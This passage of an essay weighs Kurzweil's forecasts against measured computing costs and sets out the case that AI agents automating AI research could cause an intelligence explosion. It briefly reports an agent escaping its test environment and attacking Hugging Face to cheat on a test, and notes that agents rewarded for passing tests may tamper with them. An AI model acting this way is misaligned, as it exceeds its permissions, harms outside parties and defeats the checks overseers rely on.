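The gap between Kurzweil's formula and actual computing per dollar is growing because the formula's doubling time is too short. The formula predicts that computing per dollar will be doubling every ten and a half months by 2026. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 1.7 years since 2023, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. Three years is a short period to judge by, since there was almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then a rapid rise as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. But the doubling time is also about 1.7 years over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar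 as its P100 did in 2016, while the formula predicts an increase of about 800 times. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an older Epoch AI study, found even slower doubling, every 2.07 years for the graphics chips that AI researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the fastest ones.

Kurzweil attributed the shrinking doubling time to growing spending. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. New chips take years to design, so some of the benefit may not have appeared yet. But the doubling time should have fallen below a year by now, and no series shows that it has.

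If the price of computing keeps falling at the measured rate, $1,000 will buy the capacity of one human brain in about 2037, fourteen years later than Kurzweil forecast. It will buy the capacity of all human brains in the 2090s, instead of in 2049 as he expected. The second delay matters more for his thesis because his case for a singularity in 2045 depends on computing at that scale.

### The dated forecasts

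Kurzweil also made forecasts that do not depend on the exact curve. He expected a supercomputer to match his estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by 2010. The fastest machine at the end of that year, China's Tianhe-1A, reached about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ on the standard benchmark. Its successor, Tianhe-2, passed the target in 2013. Being three years late is a good result, given that the best supercomputers in 2001 were thousands of times too slow. His forecast that personal computers would reach the same speed by around 2020 failed badly. At the end of 2025, $1,000 of AI chips had only about a hundredth of the required speed. Governments could make up for slow progress in computing per dollar by building larger supercomputers, an option households did not have.

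Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. Chipmakers are still shrinking transistors, but more slowly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025, and despite the name, the transistors on these chips are still tens of nanometres apart. Kurzweil therefore underestimated how long integrated circuits would keep improving, though he was too optimistic about computing as a whole. Manufacturers do stack memory chips, a step towards his three-dimensional circuits, but carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon. Integrated circuits, his fifth paradigm, are still in use, so his theory that a new paradigm takes over from an exhausted one has had no new test since 2001.

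Kurzweil expected computers that could read and understand documents in the 2010s. By the end of that decade, programs could find answers in a short passage about as well as people on some tests, but systems that could discuss almost any document became widely available only in the early 2020s. His forecast was only a few years early, though many experts had doubted it. Language models learned to use language by reading an enormous amount of text, which reverses the order he predicted. He thought engineers would first build machines that understood language and then have them read the world's literature.

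Kurzweil's forecast date for nanobots is still four years away, and nobody has built one that can travel through a living brain and record its connections. Brain mapping has advanced by slicing up dead tissue, a cruder method that Kurzweil expected to come first. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has several hundred thousand times as many.

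### The complexity brake

Neuroscience turned out not to be the bottleneck that Kurzweil and two of his best-known critics had expected. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review, that running existing software faster would not produce a singularity. They thought it would also take much smarter software, which no one could write until scientists had a deep understanding of human cognition.

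Allen and Greaves thought such understanding would come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. In passages reproduced on the website *Existential risk from AI*, they define it as a general pattern in science, in which researchers need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the further they get into a natural system. Breakthroughs also arrive irregularly, so nobody can predict their timing by extending a curve. Their main example was the brain. In a paragraph quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that scientists find more variation among neurons the more closely they look.

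Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. He made two main points, both quoted at length in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011). First, he argued that an overall trend, such as the smooth path of computing prices, can be predictable even when the individual inventions behind it are not. He compared this to thermodynamics, whose laws predict a gas's temperature and pressure very well even though nobody can say where one molecule will go. Second, he repeated his argument that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, and estimated that the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern-recognition units.

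Kurzweil's comparison with a gas explains why random surprises might cancel out, but not why the average should stay on any particular curve. Since 2001, the price of computing has drifted a long way from his curve. Gas molecules also behave the same way in every decade, whereas research projects depend on shared budgets and a few factories, so a single obstacle can slow them all. His point about repetition is stronger, but a compact design can still be hard to discover.

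AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument as a series of premises and lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves quickly dismissed the third because AI research did not seem to be improving exponentially and would face the same brake. But the third route worked. Engineers can train a neural network without a theory of how people understand sentences. They choose a network and a goal, such as predicting the next word of a text, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions improve. Allen and Greaves may be right about neuroscience, since scientists still lack a detailed account of human cognition, but AI could advance without one.

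Kurzweil was better placed to predict this. In the same reply, he remarked that much of AI had "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions", but he presented reverse-engineering the brain as a way to speed up the work. His software forecast was much more accurate than Allen and Greaves's, though the progress came mostly through a method he had ranked second.

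### S-curves and the choice of milestones

Theodore Modis, the physicist whose 28 milestones Kurzweil used as evidence, rejects the conclusion that Kurzweil drew from them. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. It follows a logistic curve, in which the speed of growth depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left:

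dX/dt = α · X · (1 − X/M)

M is the ceiling and α sets the steepness. While X is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. By the time X reaches about 13% of the ceiling, the curve clearly departs from an exponential. Modis therefore thinks that a trend that still looks exponential but has begun to affect society seriously has perhaps a seven- to fourteenfold increase left, which is far too little for a singularity.

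Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but says new curves keep replacing old ones. Modis answers that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which levels off too. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of such forecasts, Kurzweil maintains that the two disagree only about how long the larger curve will take to level off.

Early data cannot settle that disagreement. Far below the ceiling, the solution of the equation is approximately

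X ≈ M · exp(α · (t − t₀))

where t₀ is the date of the midpoint. Someone who makes the ceiling ten times higher and moves the midpoint later by ln(10)/α gets exactly the same early curve. So a good fit to early data does not reveal the height of the ceiling, and anyone who names one has to rely on other knowledge.

Modis's own examples show how wrong such estimates can be. By 2012, cumulative US oil production had closely followed an S-curve for decades and was well past its midpoint. Yearly output should have kept falling, but fracking raised it to record levels by 2018, much as Kurzweil would expect when a new method replaces an exhausted one. Modis also thought the number of transistors on a processor would grow less than eightfold from its level at the time. Nvidia's largest chip of 2012 had about 7 billion transistors, and each of the two chips in its Blackwell processor, announced in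 2024, has about 104 billion.

The milestones present a different problem. To turn a list of dates into a curve, Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the major milestones are equally important. With I for importance and ΔT for the gap to the next milestone, the added complexity is

ΔC = I / ΔT

Under this definition, halving the gap doubles the complexity. The curve is only another way of plotting the dates, so it depends entirely on which events the compiler includes.

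Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the milestones up to the 1990s. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that the exponential implied further milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis saw none. The logistic curve put the next milestone at about 2033. This seems to favour the logistic curve, though someone who counted smartphones and CRISPR gene editing could find milestones close to 2008 and 2015. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) also adds the emergence of AI in 2023 to the list, ten years before the logistic forecast, and puts the next milestone around 2050.

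In the 2025 study, Modis grouped 128 events since the domestication of fire into 14 milestones, using lists from the astronomer Carl Sagan, ChatGPT, a Nobel laureate, and himself and a colleague. He concludes that complexity is now at its peak and will soon decline. The evidence for a peak is thin. Modis writes that every milestone before the Renaissance fits a plain exponential, so the departure from that curve comes from the last few milestones. AI has no complexity value yet, because the formula requires the date of the milestone that follows it.

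### Whether cheap computing speeds up everything else

Even if computing had followed Kurzweil's curve, the rest of technology might not have, the Australian economist John Quiggin objected in *Singularity draft review* (2005), which he posted as John Q. He wrote that people who work with computers felt that everything was accelerating, while progress in most other fields had slowed to a crawl. His copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. He added that Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation before, and that recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

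One reader replied that the delay was legal rather than technological, because a contract with a local publisher would have got Quiggin the book much sooner. Another, Tyler Emerson, defended Kurzweil's forecast for computing by citing the century-long trend and calculations of how much computing a kilogram of matter could do in principle. But Quiggin had already accepted that computers might keep improving for decades, and was asking how much of the economy would improve as a result.

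Quiggin's answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly people respond when computing gets cheaper. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the price is p, total spending on computing is proportional to

p^(1 − ε)

Suppose the price of computing halves ten times. If the elasticity of demand, ε, is 1.2, people buy so much more computing that their spending on it quadruples. Computing then takes over a growing share of the economy, and each activity that becomes digital starts to improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990. If ε is 0.8, spending falls to a quarter of its original level, computing becomes almost free, and the economy goes on as before. Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps growth steady, which economists call a knife-edge.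 In 2005 Quiggin thought the true value was slightly above 1.

Quiggin (2026) reissued the review in October as *The Singularity has been postponed*. He writes that it already contained the analysis economists now need for AI, and jokes in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. A second reissue in November, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applies the argument to the companies building data centres. Quiggin thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unaffected, in which case most of the money invested in data centres would be lost. He adds that nobody can tell for sure.

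In Epoch AI's data, the price of a given amount of AI chip performance fell by about 60% between early 2023 and the end of 2025, while spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold. If lower prices explained all the growth in demand, the elasticity would be about 4. But AI models also became far more useful during those years, so buyers would have wanted more chips even at the old price. The buyers were also mostly companies betting on future demand, and Quiggin asks whether their customers will pay enough to justify the bet.

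William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, turned a similar idea into measurements in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). In his analysis, the effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour and materials. If it replaces them easily, the economy shifts towards its fastest-improving part and overall growth keeps accelerating. Otherwise, the scarce conventional inputs hold growth back, however cheap computing becomes.

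An approaching singularity of this kind should be visible in national statistics long before it arrives. Productivity growth should speed up, and the share of national income going to the owners of capital, which includes computers and software, should rise towards 100%. Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing instead. *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon*, a report on his work reposted by C C (2018), notes that there was no systematic rise in unemployment either. According to a reader's tally in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, five of the seven tests showed no sign of a singularity, and the trends in the other two would take more than a century to produce one.

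Kurzweil had argued in his 2005 book that official statistics understate growth because they miss much of the improvement in the quality of goods. They probably do, but the undercount would have to keep growing to make productivity growth appear to slow down. A better reply to Nordhaus is that his tests can detect only a change that has already spread through the economy. The final version of his paper came out in 2021, before companies had AI agents that could do much useful work, and a feedback loop confined to a few AI laboratories would hardly affect national productivity at first. The tests are good evidence that cheap computing alone had not set off accelerating growth, but much weaker evidence about the effect of machines that can do research.

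### Progress without a unit

Only a narrow part of the law has held up. Computing is still getting exponentially cheaper, and has done so for much longer than many engineers expected. But the second exponential, which was supposed to make the doublings come faster and faster, has failed, and so has the forecast that $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a human brain's by 2023. Engineers also did not get the software by scanning brains, as Kurzweil assumed they would, although machines that handle language arrived close to his schedule.

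The more general claim, that technological progress speeds up, is much harder to judge. Kurzweil's unit is the amount of progress made in one year at the rate of 2000, and the historian Michael Bess examines the consequences in *Appendix L*. On this scale, the whole twentieth century made only twenty years of progress. Kurzweil expected the next twenty years' worth to take fourteen years, and the twenty after that to take seven. So the periods from 2000 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2021 should each have brought as much progress as the whole twentieth century, which included antibiotics, aeroplanes, nuclear power, the computer and the electrification of most homes.

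Few people would accept that, but there is no way to prove them right. Computing power and its price can be measured, so the 2001 formula could be shown to be wrong by a factor of several hundred. There is no common unit for comparing advances as different as smartphones and antibiotics, so someone who thinks progress in general is accelerating can always choose examples that agree. Critics who say that progress is too slow have the same problem. AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves called brain research slow and its goal distant without measuring either, which is not enough to rule out success by 2045.

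## The case that AI agents will set off an explosion by automating AI research

The heads of several large AI companies now say the singularity is close or has already begun. Some of them mean little more than that AI is improving fast. But researchers inside and outside the companies have worked out a more specific argument, in which AI agents take over AI research and produce better agents, which speed up the research further.

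### What the heads of AI companies mean by "singularity"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that humanity was already "past the event horizon". He called the change gentle because people get used to each new ability soon after it arrives. He wrote that exponential progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, but "it's one smooth curve". This view of progress closely resembles Kurzweil's, and Altman also expected people to merge with machines, though slowly.

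Altman thought the most significant use of AI might be to speed up AI research, and imagined a decade of research taking a year or even a month. He described the help researchers already got from AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". These ideas fit badly with the smooth curve, because doing ten years of research in a month means working 120 times faster, and a speedup that large would visibly bend the curve.

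In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

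By December Altman was placing the singularity in the future again. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Within the previous eighteen months he had placed humanity past the event horizon and inside the singularity. This time he seemed to use the word for something like Vinge's event horizon, since he stressed how hard it is to have any intuition about models much smarter than people. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well, and wanted governments to limit how far AI may outpace human understanding.

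Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, ended a product presentation in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He chose the line deliberately, according to Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. Hassabis explained that by "singularity" he means "the era that we're in", which seems to blur the difference between approaching the singularity and being in it. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said that he had used provocative terms partly to make governments and economists prepare. He still expected AGI around 2030, and at an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) he said that it could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster.

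Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity", and compared it to an event horizon because there is no way back. LaPresse (2026) reported the remark alongside news that xAI had just closed a $20 billion funding round. Later that month he called Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another, "the very early stages of the singularity". Ma (2026) points out in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that people may have written some of the most sensational posts themselves, or told their agents what to write.

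Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In an essay of June 2026, Amodei bases his expectations on scaling laws, the measured relationships between the computing power put into a model and its performance. If they hold for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such progress needs more and more chips and money, but it does not need AI that improves AI, so it could continue for years without an intelligence explosion.

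The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Altman and Musk had never defined "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he considered several possible meanings, including growth beyond human control, Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and found that none described the world of 2026. He thought "foothills" was a safer term.

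All these men have led businesses that profit when investors expect a great deal from AI. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its stock-market launch in November 2026. Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean left to start another, Discovery Loop. Even warnings can serve a company's interests. When Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse him of using frightening scenarios as marketing, or of seeking rules that would protect Anthropic's lead. The leaders' announcements are therefore weak evidence that anything has begun. The argument about automated research has to be judged separately from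 them, and several of the people who make it have no AI company to promote.

### From a program that rewrites itself to a company full of agents

The newer claim concerns one industry over months or years, whereas Kurzweil's law covers all technology over centuries, and evolution before that. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning.

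Such a claim is easier to test than a law of history because companies can measure how quickly their own models improve, without needing a unit that compares smartphones with antibiotics. But choosing a unit is still a problem. A new method may let a company run the same model for less money, or produce a model that can do things no earlier model could. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how best to combine these gains into one measure of software quality.

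Earlier writers mostly imagined a single machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", wrote about a "seed AI", a program that understands its own source code and rewrites it again and again. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom summed up the process in a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom expected the nature of the growth to change at a "crossover", after which the system itself supplies most of the effort. The popular version still centres on one machine. For example, an encyclopedia summary quoted in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes an "upgradable intelligent agent" that goes through successive cycles of self-improvement.

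Modern language models do not fit this picture well. A model's abilities depend on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read through them and correct a mistake the way a programmer corrects a line of code. To get a better model, researchers collect and filter data, try changes to the training method on small models, repair the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and then start a new training run. However intelligent an AI system was, it would still have to do all this. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In the newer account, it is a whole company, including its agents, staff, data and chips.

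This makes the process more gradual than Yudkowsky's. Agents can do 1% of a company's research, then 30%, then 90%, and Bostrom's crossover lies somewhere along the way. It also means that people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether the process has started, because they define it differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about OpenAI's research on his weblog, uses the term for any case in which AI systems help to train their successors (Willison 2026). Hassabis calls the present stage "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive but the systems do not improve on their own.

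### How the workforce could grow

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI agents enlarge a company's research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Agents add to the workforce because they can do a growing range of research tasks and do them faster. The company can put software improvements to use in its research almost immediately. If agents find a way to run a model with half the computing power, for example, the company can run twice as many agents on the same chips the next day.

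The authors give several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, and it has many clear measures of success. Automating it gives a company an advantage over its competitors. AI companies also know this work better than any other, and have detailed records of how their own staff do it.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so this kind of feedback is not new, but machines may now do a larger share of the work. Suppose a project consists of 100 days of tasks that must be done one after another, and agents become ten times faster at the tasks they handle. If they handle half of the work, the project still takes 55 days, which is only 1.8 times as fast. If they handle 90%, it takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast. The project becomes ten times as fast only if they handle all of it. The same improvement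 in agents therefore speeds up research much more near full automation, and a few tasks that only people can do may greatly limit the overall speedup.

To see how large the workforce could become, Chan and colleagues divide the text that a company's computers can generate in a day by the text that a day of research takes. They measure text in tokens, the short pieces of words that language models process. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, agents wrote about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as one working day. So the workforce would be

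10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. The authors allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. OpenAI also needs its chips to serve customers, so the last column of the table shows the result if only a tenth of this capacity went to research.

| Tokens for one day of research | Researchers, using all the capacity | Researchers, using a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 2 million | 200,000 |
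| 500,000 | 20 million | 2 million |
| 50,000 | 200 million | 20 million |

The estimate makes the large assumption that agents will match experts and cost no more to run than today's. The test measured how much text agents produced in up to eight hours, not how much they would need to produce to match an expert's day of work. Better agents may also think for longer and so use more tokens. But the estimate could be far too high without changing the conclusion, because the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, and even 200,000 agents would be many times that number.

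It is less clear what 20 million artificial researchers could achieve. Copies of one model may try the same ideas, and they would all have to share the company's chips for their experiments. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth of their researchers. This is a reasonable argument that researchers matter, but having ten times as many could speed up progress far less than having a tenth as many would slow it.

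The second part of the mechanism is how quickly the workforce grows once agents do all the research. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same budget would pay for a hundred times as many agents in eight months to just over two years. Some of the fall comes from better hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer. For comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow a hundredfold.

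Chan and colleagues do not think this is conclusive, because diminishing returns could offset the extra effort and a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit what the workforce learns. Under their central estimates, though, research would still go ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Data could also run short, since the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, and agents could learn AI research in the same way. This works less well in biology, where an attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

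Time is another limit, since a large training run can take three months or more. However many agents a company has, it can't build on the new model until the run ends. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model repeatedly or by training more efficiently, but the authors don't know by how much. They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion and that the evidence is consistent with it. They judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to set one off, but are probably getting close.

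### Growth without a feedback loop

A related argument does not require AI to speed up its own development. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare the growth of research effort by humans and by AI. Human effort grows by about 4% a year, while the number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold and efficiency grows 10-fold.

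While AI contributes little research, its growth hardly affects the total. This changes abruptly around the time AI does as much research as humans. If both trends continue, total research effort grows by about 8% in the year that ends twelve months before parity, doubles in the following year, and grows 13-fold in the year after parity. The authors conclude that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. At that speed, they write, only about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test.

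The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on what counts as research effort. Systems that cannot do a researcher's job add nothing to that effort, even if there are millions of them, so the date of parity depends on their ability and cannot be worked out from the growth rate alone. The authors also expect much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields like drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. An explosion inside AI research could therefore come well before any comparable change in the rest of technology, and might not cause one.

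### Software, chip design and chip factories

The software loop is one of three that Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods while running on existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems design better chips. In the chip-production loop, they help build more chips and the factories, machines and power stations that this requires.

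The loops differ most in their generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to produce better or more numerous AI systems. A better way of running a model can do so within a day, and a better training method within months. A new chip design needs testing and manufacture first, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Altman was describing the chip-production loop when he imagined robots that mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. Engineers would have to make the first million of these "the old-fashioned way", as he put it.

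This explains why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. It also means that the failure of a software-driven explosion would not rule out every other kind. If the software loop slowed because researchers had found most of the improvements that today's chips allow, better chips would make new experiments possible, and more chips would allow more of them. In a 2026 analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, Davidson and three co-authors modelled software and hardware together. They found that automation could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate, provided that automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware.

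The slower loops would also be much easier to notice. A company could run the software loop inside its own data centres, and outsiders might learn little until it released a new product. Doubling the world's output of chips would require buying machinery, land and electricity, and getting help from suppliers in several countries.

Solomonoff's example of AI systems that design their own faster computers and the core of Kurzweil's mathematical model both describe a chip-technology loop. Kurzweil's forecast also depended on better AI software, but his equations contain no term for it. Improvement in AI software is now at the centre of the debate.

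### Whether AI research can check its own progress

Agents learn most easily when a computer can check whether their results are good. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks AI research meets this condition well enough for agents to master it soon. Until the autumn of 2026, he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. That November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly by 2027.

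He changed his mind largely because of mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Progress was fastest in areas where results are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

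He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, and many of their problems are valuable mainly because they lead to new theories. AI companies want models that work better, whether or not anyone can explain the improvement, so trying thousands of unoriginal ideas would help them more than it would help mathematicians. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that almost all current language models use. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, since some of the main ideas were already known. A persistent agent with broad knowledge of the literature might have put them together.

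The transformer looks easier to discover in hindsight than it was. In 2015, researchers could have combined known ideas in many other ways, most of which would have failed, and someone had to pay for the experiments to find out which worked. Although the transformer shows that an important discovery need not involve deep theory, we cannot infer from it how many failed experiments an agent would have to run to make one.

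The most pointed objection came from Cindy Wu, who wrote on X that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before agents can improve a score, somebody has to define one that they can raise only by improving what it is meant to measure. An agent rewarded for passing tests, for instance, may learn to tamper with the tests. Wu thinks that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that resist this kind of cheating, which requires carefully made data and training environments. If she is right, agents may automate the part of AI research that is easy to specify, while people continue to do the rest.

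In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) gave examples of measures he considers hard to fake. The simplest is how well a model predicts text kept out of its training data. Others are how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that good learning methods tend to be general. Researchers built the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to be good at producing text and images. Developers first tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on school mathematics and simple programs, and the approach later helped in many other fields.

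This generality is a good answer to part of Wu's worry. If agents find a training method that raises one score by a trick, the trick will usually fail on tests they did not use, and developers can hold some tests back to catch it. But agents that try millions of ideas will eventually find some that happen to do well on every available test, so people will need to keep writing new ones. Patel's measures also take very different amounts of time. Researchers can check text prediction in a small model within hours, but to find out how many open problems a new model solves, they must first train it at full size, perhaps for months. Fast checks help automation only to the extent that they predict the results of the slow ones.

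Patel's answer on data draws on a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, than better designs did. Most of the gains came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. These are jobs for machine learning researchers, and therefore for agents that can replace them, so the finding supports Wu less than it first appears to. The study covers only pre-training and data that developers have published. It cannot show how much companies owe to the private tasks and environments they use in later stages of training, where Wu's problem of defining success is most severe.

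Patel thinks current agents are still worse than humans at almost everything. For example, he says a system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem cannot edit his videos. But he expects narrow skill at AI research to be enough to set off an explosion, because that research would produce systems with wider abilities. He forecasts that agents that excel at AI research would make as much progress in one year as was made between OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026.

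### The argument beside Kurzweil's

Set against the eight steps of Kurzweil's argument, the case for automated AI research keeps surprisingly little.

| Kurzweil's premise | Its place in the newer argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Each stage supplies better tools for the next | Stays, but only within AI development |
| 2. Technology continues biological evolution | Drops out |
| 3. New paradigms replace exhausted ones | Becomes optional, since the loop could start with present methods |
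| 4. Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper | Becomes optional, since software could improve on existing chips |
| 5. In the 2020s, $1,000 buys the capacity of a brain | Gives way to the number of AI researchers that a company can run |
| 6. Scientists scan and model the brain | Drops out, since developers train models on data |
| 7. Machines at human level quickly pass humans | Stays, and does most of the work |
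| 8. Humans merge with the machines | Drops out |

Several of these changes make the argument stronger. Computing per dollar has fallen hundreds of times short of Kurzweil's curve, but that shortfall does not weaken the argument, because a company can buy more chips than any household and improve the software that runs on them. The argument also does not require nanobots to map a living brain. Evidence that medicine or transport has stagnated does not refute a claim about AI laboratories.

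The argument from automated AI research needs premises that Kurzweil's did not. Agents have to take over nearly all of the research, including the parts that are hard to check. Extra research effort has to produce enough progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, without a matching increase in chips. Improvements also have to feed back into the research quickly. Kurzweil could allow for people doing much of the work throughout, because his curve had supposedly been rising since long before computers existed.

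The two sides also disagree about the recent past. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the last century's rate of progress as roughly steady, and regard a century of progress in ten years as an extraordinary break. Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century's progress would take only twenty years at the rate of 2000. Achieving it in ten would require twice that rate, which he expected by 2010. By his law, the pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as an explosion should have been normal for the past sixteen years.

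Without a universal curve, forecasters also cannot read off a date for the singularity. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the recent growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete, and tentatively suggest that agents will handle research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of their co-authors, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, based on his own reading of the public evidence. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the probability that an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. These are personal judgements, and the two did not regard the gap between 20% and 50% as very large.

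Chan and colleagues drop Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, and so return to Good's problem of a machine that leaves humans behind. They mention interfaces that might let people think much faster, but only in a note, as a speculative benefit of AI. They warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice when something has gone wrong. Kurzweil thought that stopping the process would mean repealing capitalism, but Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of slowing it down and to require companies to report how much AI research they have automated.

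## The case that the explosion will be a society of minds

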